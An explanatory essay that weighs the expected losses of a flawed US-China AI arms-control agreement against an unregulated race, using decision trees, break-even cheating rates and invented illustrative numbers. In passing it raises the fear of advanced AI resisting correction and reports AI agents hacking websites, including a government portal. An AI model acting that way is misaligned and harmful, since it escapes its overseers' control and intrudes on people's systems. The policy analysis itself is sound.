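# Comparing the expected risks of an imperfect AI arms-control agreement with those of an unregulated AI race

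## The choice between a flawed agreement and a race

Under an AI arms-control agreement, rival states would each limit their development of advanced AI in return for the others accepting the same limit. No such agreement exists. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are competing to build the most capable systems, and informed people disagree over whether an agreement would make the world safer. One side might secretly violate it or withdraw, and even if everyone complied, the benefits of more advanced AI would arrive later. In a race, where rivals develop AI without binding limits, one side may gain lasting dominance, or the rivals may build something that none of them can control. Comparing the two options means estimating how likely each bad outcome is under each option and how bad it would be.

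The argument is familiar from nuclear weapons. In his *American University Commencement* address, John F. Kennedy (10 June 1963) announced new talks with the Soviet Union. According to the JFK Library, the subject was a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests (a more limited treaty followed that summer). He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Kennedy conceded that no treaty "can provide absolute security against the risks of deception and evasion", but he argued that one could still offer far more security and far fewer risks than an uncontrolled arms race.

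Kennedy attached two conditions. Enforcement had to be effective enough, and the treaty had to be sufficiently in the interests of those who signed it. Good enforcement reduces what a party can gain by cheating before the others respond, while a treaty that serves its signers gives them less reason to cheat. Where both conditions fail, the treaty may well be worse than the race, and Kennedy's argument allows for that. He did not quantify the risks of either, but he rejected perfection as the standard. Any treaty can be evaded, so a critic who shows that a party could evade a particular one still has to show that the race is safer.

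### What an agreement could limit

A modern AI system gets most of its abilities in training, when thousands of specialised chips adjust the numbers inside a model over weeks or months. Developers measure the size of a training run in arithmetical operations, and larger runs have generally produced more capable systems. A treaty could therefore cap the operations in any one run. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned for many years about machines more capable than people, made such a cap central to their November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. But researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation, so a run of the permitted size yields a better system each year. For this reason, Scher and his colleagues would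 also restrict some kinds of research, and they concede that new methods could still undermine their scheme.

Another possible target is computing power, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Chips are physical objects, few firms make the best ones, and a large data centre draws so much electricity that it is hard to hide. The current limits on chips are one-sided, however, because Washington decides what Chinese buyers may have. In November 2026 the most advanced chip they could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The controls also have gaps. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing in early December that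 he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips. Meanwhile the Chinese firm Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips. Unlike export controls, a mutual limit would have Beijing's consent, but inspectors would still have to find smuggled chips and count those made in China.

An agreement could also forbid AI capabilities beyond some point, such as the ability to carry out AI research without people. This limit comes closest to what the parties fear, but it is harder to verify than a limit on chips because outsiders cannot see what a system can do by inspecting a building. Capabilities show up in tests, which the developer usually runs.

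### How an agreement could fail

An imperfect agreement is a mutual limit that a party can break without certain or timely detection. People worry most about secret violations. A government might train a forbidden system in an undeclared data centre, or in a declared one under a false description. Some violations achieve little, since a laboratory that runs somewhat over the cap may gain nothing that its rivals cannot match in a month. A decisive violation is a secret breach that the other side does not answer in time and that gives the violator a lasting advantage. The response window is the time in which the other side can still discover a breach and act on it. The risk from an imperfect agreement depends as much on the length of this window as on how often parties cheat.

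An agreement can also collapse openly, when a party announces that it is leaving or stops complying without hiding it. The rivals then resume the race, though perhaps not in the same relative positions as before. A state that kept its chip factories busy and its research teams together will restart faster than one that did not.

A treaty between the United States and China would not bind other countries, which could come closer to catching up the longer the two leaders paused development. The two could respond by controlling the supply of chips, but the treaty's success would then depend partly on countries that had not signed it.

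Inspection also creates a security risk, because inspectors who see enough to be sure that a training run is legal may see enough to copy its methods or steal the finished model. Tighter inspection makes a secret violation less likely but a leak more likely, and a leak could speed up the rival the treaty was meant to slow down. Even a treaty without any of these faults would sacrifice some benefits, in medicine for example, because advanced AI would arrive later.

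### Two kinds of loss, and how to count them

The bad outcomes fall into two groups. The first is shared catastrophe, which would ruin every party, and the main example is the loss of human control over AI. The comparison with Kennedy's time is imperfect here because a bomb has no aims, while people fear that an advanced AI system might pursue ends its makers never intended and resist correction. If that happened, it would matter little whose laboratory had built the system. The second is rival dominance, in which the other side gains lasting superiority without a catastrophe. An American official who fears Chinese dominance and a Chinese official who fears American dominance fear different outcomes, and each might welcome the one the other fears.

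A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly one should expect something. One can estimate the probability of a dice roll by counting throws, but there are no past AI treaties or losses of control over superhuman machines to count. The probabilities in this debate are therefore degrees of belief. Evidence can support these judgements well or poorly, and two careful people may hold different ones.

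Much of the argument depends on conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. In an invented example, the chance of a shared catastrophe is 5% if the parties keep an agreement and 30% after a decisive violation, and the chance of a decisive violation is 20%. Out of a hundred possible futures under the agreement, the parties keep it in eighty, and four of those end in catastrophe. Someone cheats decisively in the other twenty, and six of those end in catastrophe, so the overall chance is 10%. If the chance in a race is 15%, the agreement carries less risk of catastrophe, even though it has a one-in-five chance of being decisively violated. If the chance in a race is only 8%, the race does. The rate of cheating is the same in both comparisons, so it cannot by itself show which course is safer.

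Catastrophe is one of several possible losses, which differ in size. Expected loss accounts for these differences by multiplying each outcome's loss by its probability and adding the results. A householder with a one-in-200 chance of losing a $400,000 house to fire has an expected loss of $2,000, and can compare that with the price of insurance. Similarly, a 2% chance of losing 1,000 units (an expected loss of 20) is worse than a 30% chance of losing 50 (an expected loss of 15), although the second event is fifteen times as likely. Losses from AI are hard to express in common units. Human control over the future has no market price, and people who agree on every probability may still disagree about how much worse a shared catastrophe would be than living under a rival's dominance.

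### The two positions

MIRI's draft treaty rests on the claim that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) too early carries catastrophic risks, including human extinction caused by AI with the wrong aims, instability between states, and misuse by malicious people. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt the dangerous part of AI development until it can proceed without those risks, while people could keep using today's safer systems. The treaty assumes that the parties do not trust each other, so verification is central to it. MIRI admits that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. *Plan A* (July 2026), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also argues for an agreement, with a verification scheme and risk estimates.

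David Sacks, an investor who became the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, rejected the idea in September 2026, saying there is no trust between the two countries and no way to verify compliance. Dodge and Hochberg had argued in July that Beijing would cheat. If these critics are right, the United States would stop while China carried on in secret. Americans would then face a dominant rival without having avoided the catastrophe, since China would still be building the dangerous system. The administration has taken a similar position in public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November, AsiaOne reported, that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks.

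Both sides of this debate accept that there is distrust, so Sacks's stronger point is about verification, which can be tested against evidence about instruments, inspectors and data centres. The claim that "Beijing would cheat" is less clear. It may mean that China would break some of the rules, which is a fair guess about most large states and most treaties. An agreement would be riskier than a race only if the cheating were large, went unanswered, and happened often enough to outweigh whatever danger the agreement removes.

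The critics' two objections leave open how dangerous a race would be. Someone who thinks a race has an even chance of ending in catastrophe can accept a great deal of cheating on an agreement, while someone who puts that chance at one in a thousand has little reason to accept any. The advocates' case is also incomplete, because a high estimate of the race's risk does not show that a treaty would lower it, especially if a violator rushes in secret and takes less care than an open competitor would.

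Kennedy's second condition also bears on what Beijing would do. Cheating is less attractive to Chinese leaders if they believe that an uncontrolled system would ruin China too. At a meeting with Donald Trump on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This is weak evidence that they believe this, because a government that intended to cheat would have strong reason to use the same words.

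### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI without limiting it. On 24 September, He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, announced that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations (秦, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Xi was then on a state visit to the United States, and by its end he and Trump had agreed to establish a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House called AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and promised the next exchange by November, while the Chinese State Council used "AI" and promised the exchange in November. Neither text caps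 training runs, chips or capabilities, or provides for verification.

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. That could help a later agreement, since states that test models in similar ways would find it easier to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability. But exchanging methods would not oblige either side to stop when a test goes badly.

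The incident channel addresses the danger that, during a race, one government mistakes an AI agent's intrusion for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who was referring to OpenAI agents that hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. A telephone line might prevent an accidental war, but whether this one can depends on details that were still unsettled before the November summit. The investor Stephen Wu asked who sits at each end of the line and whether the text defines an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution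 told the paper that a broader agreement, an arms-control treaty for AI, was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". His political forecast does not address whether such a treaty would be desirable.

Trump and Xi came closer to a rule when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not undertake major military actions autonomously. Trump also said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The understanding covers military use of AI but not its development. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They have also yet to decide what counts as a major military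 action.

It is unconfirmed whether the promised November session of the China–US AI dialogue took place. A Taiwanese news report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網), gave the date as 27 November and described preparatory contacts over the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri was still proposing in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system.

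The competition continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new rules against remote access to advanced chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. In early December, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain". Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

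## The expected-loss calculation and its break-even point

A government choosing between an agreement and a race can draw the choice as a decision tree, which starts from the options and splits wherever events could go more than one way. Each path ends in an outcome with a loss. To find an option's expected loss, the government multiplies the loss on each of its paths by that path's probability and adds the results. The simplest tree that captures the dispute has one path for the race and two for the agreement, since the rival may keep the agreement or violate it decisively.

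### The branches and their losses

In a race, a shared catastrophe happens with probability pR and costs L. If it doesn't happen, the rival may still gain lasting superiority, with probability qR and a loss of D. The expected loss of the race, R, is therefore:

R = pR·L + (1 − pR)·qR·D

The factor (1 − pR) prevents double counting, because a rival can dominate only in the futures that escape catastrophe.

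An agreement that everyone keeps has an expected loss K:

K = pA·L + d

Some risk of catastrophe, pA, remains even when both sides observe the limit, because the permitted systems may be dangerous, a country outside the agreement may catch up, and development will presumably resume one day. The term d is the loss from benefits that arrive late. There is no term for dominance, on the assumption that a limit both sides observe leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged.

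If the rival commits a decisive violation, the expected loss V is:

V = pV·L + (1 − pV)·qV·D + d

The side that complied still bears the losses from the delay and now faces a rival with a head start, so qV will usually be well above qR. It is harder to say whether pV is higher or lower than pR, because a violator working in secret may cut corners, but one programme is running instead of two.

The government doesn't know in advance which agreement it will get. If v is the probability of a decisive violation, the agreement as a whole costs (1 − v)·K + v·V. Setting this equal to R and solving for v gives the break-even point:

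v* = (R − K) / (V − K)

The numerator is how much smaller the loss is under a kept agreement than under the race, and the denominator is how much a decisive violation adds to the loss under the agreement. The agreement has the lower expected loss as long as v is below v*. If K is at least as large as R, no rate of cheating is low enough, because the benefits of even perfect compliance would not exceed the harm from delay.

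### Two invented worlds

The table applies these formulas to two worlds, using invented inputs. Both worlds use L = 100, D = 30, d = 3 and qV = 0.8, so a shared catastrophe is a little over three times as bad as living under a dominant rival. The worlds differ in how dangerous the technology is and in how likely the rival is to win an open race.

| | High danger | Low danger |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in a race or after a decisive violation (pR, pV) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
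| Catastrophe under a kept agreement (pA) | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Rival dominance in a race (qR) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Expected loss of the race | 27.2 | 3.47 |
| Expected loss of a kept agreement | 8 | 3.5 |
| Expected loss of a violated agreement | 42.2 | 28.52 |
| Break-even v | 56% | none |
| Break-even v if delay costs nothing | 65% | 12% |

In the high-danger world, the race has an expected loss of 27.2, with 20 from catastrophe and 7.2 from dominance. A kept agreement reduces that loss by 19.2, and a decisive violation adds 34.2 to the loss under a kept agreement, so v* is 19.2/34.2, or 56%. This government should sign even if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to cheat and get away with it, because the race it would otherwise join has a one-in-five chance of catastrophe for everyone.

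In the low-danger world, a kept agreement has an expected loss of 3.5 and the race 3.47. Given where the numbers came from, the 0.03 difference is not meaningful, so a treaty that nobody would ever break would be about as good as the race. But any realistic chance of cheating makes the treaty much worse than the race, because the expected loss from a decisive violation is 28.52, more than eight times that of the race. Most of that loss (23.52) comes from rival dominance. A government that believes it lives in this world sees little risk of catastrophe to avoid and a strong position to lose, which is roughly the view of American critics of a treaty.

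Delay matters much more in the low-danger world. There, a perfectly kept agreement has a lower expected loss than the race only if the loss from delay, d, is below 2.97, compared with 22.2 in the high-danger world. Each unit of d lowers v* by a fixed amount, about 4 percentage points in the low-danger world and 3 in the high-danger one. The amount is fixed because the complying side bears the loss from delay whether or not the rival cheats, so d cancels out of the denominator in the formula for v*.

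The assumption that pV equals pR is also questionable. In the high-danger world, v* would rise to 72% if a secret violator ran only a 10% risk of catastrophe, and fall to 46% if haste and secrecy pushed that risk to 30%. In either case, the agreement has the lower expected loss even when the chance of decisive violation is substantial, but a government that put that chance at 60% would favor the agreement in the first case and the race in the second.

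The closest published model to this tree is in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which also weights each branch by its chance of catastrophe. The economist Li Gan sets that chance at 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do, so he treats a lone violator as less dangerous than a race. He counts gains instead of losses. Before any spending on inspection, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 in a race and 0.6 if it keeps pausing while its rival breaks out. With those payoffs, the break-even formula gives a v* of 79%. In Gan's example, each country must also pay about 0.86 for enough monitoring to deter cheating at the start of the pause. Subtracting that from both agreement branches lowers v* to 34%, so inspection costs work the same way as the delay cost. Gan chose these values to illustrate his model and says that no evidence guides the ones he puts on survival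 and strategic control.

### What goes into the chance of a decisive violation

A decisive violation takes more than an attempt to cheat, so v is a product:

v = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt escapes timely detection × chance that an undetected breach is decisive

With invented values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.8, v is 0.30. Even with a pessimistic 75% chance that the rival makes an attempt, v is well below the high-danger world's break-even point of 56%. The expected loss there is 18.3 under the agreement and 27.2 under the race. In the low-danger world, the same v gives an expected loss of 11.0 under the agreement and 3.47 under the race, and the agreement would be worse even if delay caused no loss.

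The factors are not independent, because a government's decision to cheat depends partly on whether it expects to succeed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and assume that a detected violation starts an unrestricted race. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the value of winning that race, times the chance of no catastrophe, times the first violator's chance of winning, exceeds 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the violator needs a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, it needs a little over one half.

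Aarne and Petrie treat losing the race as being as bad as catastrophe, but concede that this is unrealistic because states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. Making the same simplification in the tree means setting D equal to L, which would lower the high-danger break-even from 56% to 46%.

Deterrence can work even when detection is unlikely. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make a breach unprofitable, because a violator who is caught ends up back in the race. But a government that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so the risk depends almost entirely on whether leaders calculate as the model assumes. If they attempted a breach three times in four even though it was unprofitable, v would be 51%, close to the break-even point of 56%.

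Nuclear safeguards offer a way to think about the second factor over time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) multiplies the rate of clandestine attempts by the chance that each one escapes detection, then sums over the period. Suppose someone attempts a secret AI project once every ten years on average, and an agreement lasts ten years. If inspectors catch half of the attempts, the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.5, which gives a 39% chance of at least one. If they catch 90%, the chance falls to about 10%.

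The 90% figure is, according to the same paper, the International Atomic Energy Agency's target rate for detecting a state's diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material. The paper applies this target to undeclared enrichment, where inspectors must first find the site.

An AI agreement would need several kinds of checks, but a violator needs to get past only one and will pick the weakest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore puts the detection probability of the whole regime at roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of illegal runs in declared data centres but only half of the undeclared sites, the second factor in v is 0.5. This estimate assumes that the weakest route is practical for the violator, and it doesn't account for small violations combined across several routes.

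The third factor, whether an undetected breach is decisive, gets the least attention in public arguments. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and moves fast enough at less than 10% in its scenario. The worked example uses 40% (0.5 × 0.8). With 10% instead, v would be at most 7.5% even if the rival tried three times in four. An agreement would then have a lower expected loss than a race in the low-danger world too, provided delay caused almost no loss. But the 10% estimate comes from a scenario in which inspections work, and a state could also cheat by misusing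 a declared data centre rather than smuggling chips.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain from signing the treaty and running a covert project even if the project failed, because the treaty would slow the United States. This is a fair reason to expect attempts, but it is weakened by the fact that China would also get the American slowdown by complying. The covert project would need some further benefit to justify the risk of being caught.

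Whether a breach is decisive also depends on what the lead is for. In Gan's main calibration, the follower starts six months behind, and if it cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause, it passes the frozen leader after 12 months. Gan counts that as the loss of the leader's strategic position. But if the leader waits out the whole pause and then restarts, the leader still reaches the final milestone (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field) first, in month 39.6. The breach is therefore decisive if a temporary lead is enough to disarm or coerce the other side, but not if all that matters is who reaches the final milestone first, in which case the third factor in v is close to zero.

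### When the agreement collapses in the open

The tree so far treats every breach that inspectors catch as harmless, as though the violator apologised and everyone went back to complying. Gan's model and Aarne and Petrie's assume nearly the opposite. In both, timely detection ends the agreement and the race resumes. Governments can also walk out without cheating at all. Both cases call for another branch, with probability c and a loss that looks like the race's with the delay added:

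C = pC·L + (1 − pC)·qC·D + d

The agreement as a whole then costs (1 − v − c)·K + v·V + c·C.

This branch can change the answer. In the high-danger world, with the same factors as before, the rival attempts a breach with probability 0.75 and the other side catches half of those attempts in time, so c is 0.375 if every discovery ends the agreement. With v still at 0.30, the remaining 0.325 covers cases with no attempt and cases where an undetected breach achieves nothing decisive. If the later race is as dangerous as the one the parties avoided, and they have also incurred the full loss of 3 from delay, the loss from collapse is 30.2. The agreement's expected loss then rises from 18.3 to 26.6, barely below the race's 27.2.

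The result now depends on whether the postponed race is more or less dangerous than the original. The agreement's expected loss is 23.2 if the postponed race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, which makes the agreement better than racing immediately, but the loss rises to 30.0 at a 30% risk, which makes it worse. The two options break even at a risk of about 22%, only two percentage points above the original race's risk.

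A pause could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. It could lower the risk by giving safety researchers more time. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause at the start of the dangerous period cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, because what researchers learn protects every later stage. The model assumes that the developer then resumes the same path it would have followed without the pause.

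If a treaty collapsed, the resumed race probably wouldn't carry the same risk as the original one. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing throughout a pause, so developers restart with more of it. Aarne and Petrie describe the same danger for agreements that only monitor chips without restricting what they can do. The parties would still own large amounts of computing power and could immediately redirect it to forbidden work, which could start a faster and more dangerous race than the one they had left.

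Plan A tries to deal with this by making the build-up reversible. As Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan, if the deal broke down, the computing power added since it began would be destroyed. Each side might hold kill switches for the other's new chips, or the new data centres might be built in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed. If this worked, a collapse would return the parties to roughly their old positions. Each government would also have to accept that a rival could disable or destroy its most valuable machines.

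Discovering a violation doesn't have to end an agreement. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement can recover if the violator hasn't gained too much, perhaps by having the violator accept more intrusive inspections for a time, although finding one secret data centre would make everyone wonder whether there were others. If the agreement were repaired after half of the detected attempts, its expected loss in the worked example would be 22.4 instead of 26.6. Procedures for handling a violation may therefore be nearly as valuable as the inspectors who find it.

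### What would happen without a treaty

R is the loss from an unregulated race, but a government that refuses a treaty has other options. It might regulate its own laboratories, slow down alone, or threaten to sabotage a rival that gets too far ahead. The break-even formula still works if R is replaced with the expected loss from the best of these. In the high-danger world, an alternative with an expected loss of 15 instead of 27.2 would lower v* from 56% to 20%, so an agreement with a v of 30% would no longer be the better choice.

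In Gan's simulations, the benefit of a mutual pause depends heavily on what it is compared with. In his scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed and 27% if both pause for 12 months, a difference of 53 percentage points. But if the leader pauses alone for the same 12 months, the probability is 29%, only two points higher than with a mutual pause. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer, since a leader pausing alone for more than 12 months would be overtaken. All these figures assume that danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes, for example because it intervenes against the other's programme, and the scenario is far more dangerous than many researchers would accept.

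Domestic rules are a less predictable alternative. Gan simulates two that slow the leader late, when systems are most dangerous: a ceiling on monthly risk and a requirement that researchers work with older models. They lower the probability of catastrophe from the leader's own programme from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. But when a foreign rival is also racing, they let it catch up unrestrained, and the global probability rises from 80% to 97% and 87%. Another rule, which fixes low spending on capabilities and high spending on safety from the beginning, lowers the global probability to 41%. The baseline for a race with domestic regulation therefore depends on the rules chosen, and some are worse than no regulation.

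The threat of sabotage might slow AI development even without a treaty. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four futures: an internationally coordinated halt, an American government project racing for dominance, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which states slow AI by threatening to wreck one another's projects. They rate the standoff as a medium risk for loss of control and a high risk for war, and the American project as a high risk for both. These ratings are their judgement, and both work at MIRI and favour the halt. Still, they rate loss of control as less of a risk in the standoff than in one kind of race, so an advocate of a treaty has to show that it would be safer than the standoff as well as safer than a race.

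Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that sabotage can only delay AI projects, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without the big data centres that make good targets. If those projects also become hard to hack, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and they risk nuclear escalation. In the tree, nuclear war belongs under p along with loss of control, since it too would ruin every party. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether deterrence or a race is more likely to cause such a war.

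They also question whether a race can be taken for granted. In their view, the United States and China were not racing towards human-level AI in 2025, when governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. That evidence needs rechecking at the end of 2026, but their other point still applies. A government that races because it expects its rival to race may persuade the rival to do so. The baseline then depends partly on the choice the government is trying to evaluate.

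The assumption about what would happen without a deal also affects d, the loss from delay. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 but would have come in 2030 without a deal, so d has to cover ten years of postponed benefits. Someone who thinks domestic rules would have delayed superintelligence until 2036 anyway should count only four.

### Unequal comparisons

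In the high-danger world, it would be a mistake to reject a treaty for its flaws without making the comparison Kennedy insisted on. An agreement with a v of 0.30 has an expected loss of 18.3, mostly from cheating, but the race has an expected loss of 27.2. In the low-danger world, a critic would be right to reject the agreement, but only because the race's expected loss is 3.47, and somebody has to estimate and defend that number.

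A related mistake is to treat an argument against a unilateral halt as an argument against a mutual agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A unilateral halt resembles the violated branch of the tree with a probability of 100%. The loss on that branch is 42.2 in the high-danger world, so the institute's warning would hold even there. But the warning has little bearing on a mutual limit with inspectors, for which that branch is one possibility among several.

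Advocates make the opposite mistake when they compare a flawless treaty with the worst race they can imagine. Roussel and colleagues, who ask whether a moratorium could serve a state's own interests, assign maximum safety to a full pause and a 15% risk of catastrophe to a race. This is a reasonable simplification for their question, and they acknowledge that a lack of verification could make a moratorium unworkable. But using these two numbers to choose between a treaty and a race would leave out pA, v and d. In the high-danger world, a flawless, costless treaty would appear to save 27.2. The saving is 8.9 with a v of 0.30 and the delay cost included, and 0.6 if every detected breach ends the agreement.

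Barnett and Scher's low risk ratings for the halt can be misread in a similar way. The ratings cover loss of control, misuse and war, but Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" separately among the halt's drawbacks, so the ratings describe something like K, the agreement that holds. Gan's 80% figure for the race comes from the upper end of the range he considers. At the lower end, where the leader's programme alone would carry a 25% risk, the race carries 28%.

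The calculation also has to cover the same years for the treaty and the race. A treaty can look very safe if the calculation leaves out the risk after it expires. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a pause of, for example, five years might cut the risk substantially compared with the current race and still not be enough. In Gan's scenario, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% probability of catastrophe if the danger ends when the first country finishes, but 79% if the second country's programme then continues to completion.

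## How small changes in probability trade against each other

A treaty could lower one risk while raising another. Suppose it cut the chance of a shared catastrophe by two percentage points but raised the chance of rival dominance by five. Whether a government should accept that trade depends on its exchange rate between the two risks, which is the number of points of dominance risk it should accept to remove one point of catastrophe risk.

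The rate follows from the formula for the race's expected loss, pR·L + (1 − pR)·qR·D. An extra point of catastrophe adds a hundredth of L, but it also removes some futures in which the rival might have dominated, so the net increase is (L − qR·D)/100. An extra point of dominance adds (1 − pR)·D/100. Dividing one increase by the other gives:

exchange rate = (L − qR·D) / ((1 − pR)·D)

In the high-danger world, where L is 100, D is 30, pR is 0.20 and qR is 0.30, the rate is 91/24, or about 3.8. A one-point cut in the probability of shared catastrophe therefore offsets a rise of about 3.8 points in the probability of rival dominance. Cutting the first by two points while raising the second by five lowers the expected loss from 27.2 to 26.6. If D is 90, the rate is about 1.0, and the same change raises the expected loss from 41.6 to 43.8. If D stays at 30 and L is 1,000, the rate is about 41.

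The rate depends much more on the ratio of L to D than on the probabilities. In the low-danger world, catastrophe is a tenth as likely and dominance a sixth as likely, yet the rate is still 3.4. The ratio is a value judgement, so no evidence about chips or inspectors can settle whether living under a dominant rival would be a third as bad as a catastrophe or nearly as bad. An argument between two officials about a treaty would therefore be clearer if each stated the ratio they were assuming.

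### How risks combine and accumulate

The chance of surviving several independent risks is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Suppose humanity faces a 50% chance of losing control of AI and an independent 10% chance of a ruinous engineered pandemic. The chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Eliminating the pandemic risk would raise survival to 50%, while cutting the AI risk from 50% to 40% would raise it to 54%. Each policy cuts one risk by ten percentage points, but preventing the pandemic helps only in the half of futures where humanity keeps control of AI.

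The answer changes if the dangers are not independent. Eliminating the pandemic risk would not raise the chance of survival if the pandemic occurred only in futures where people had already lost control of AI, but would raise it by the full ten points if the two never occurred together. The dangers of a race probably overlap to some extent, since haste makes several kinds of accident more likely.

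Risks also accumulate over time. A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* discusses an example from the AI Futures Project, a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. At 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe is about 11% in a year (1 − 0.99¹²) and 45% in five years. If three companies each ran at the cap and their risks were independent, the chance would be about 30% in a single year. If the hazard instead started at 1% a month and fell steadily, halving every year, the total chance would never exceed about 16%.

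Delay therefore helps only if the hazard falls fast enough. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger one. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard and does not change step hazard. A pause stops the training of stronger models, but the existing models remain dangerous. In both cases the benefit comes from what safety researchers learn in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, a year of their work at the usual level of effort cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Timing also matters, because three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months of an 18-month period.

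### What delay is worth

The worked examples count each percentage point of catastrophe probability as one unit of harm, so a delay that does 3 units of harm is worthwhile if it lowers that probability by more than three points. But the 3 was invented, and replacing it means deciding how much the benefits of advanced AI are worth compared with survival.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Using AI for another year is worthwhile if the growth exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, which Jones puts at about six times annual consumption for an average American ($250,000 against $40,000). A 1% risk is then equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, so society should continue, while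 a 2% risk is equivalent to losing 12%, so society should stop immediately. The threshold is a risk of about 1.7%. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up".

Even at 1%, society should eventually stop using AI, because a year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption as people grow richer. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so society should use AI for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, welfare approaches a ceiling however rich people become, so society should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk.

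Jones also models a single extinction risk that people face when they adopt AI. The table gives the largest such risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies hardly any more risk than fast growth does, because welfare is already near its ceiling. Longer lives justify far more risk, because they offset the risk of death directly and an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does.

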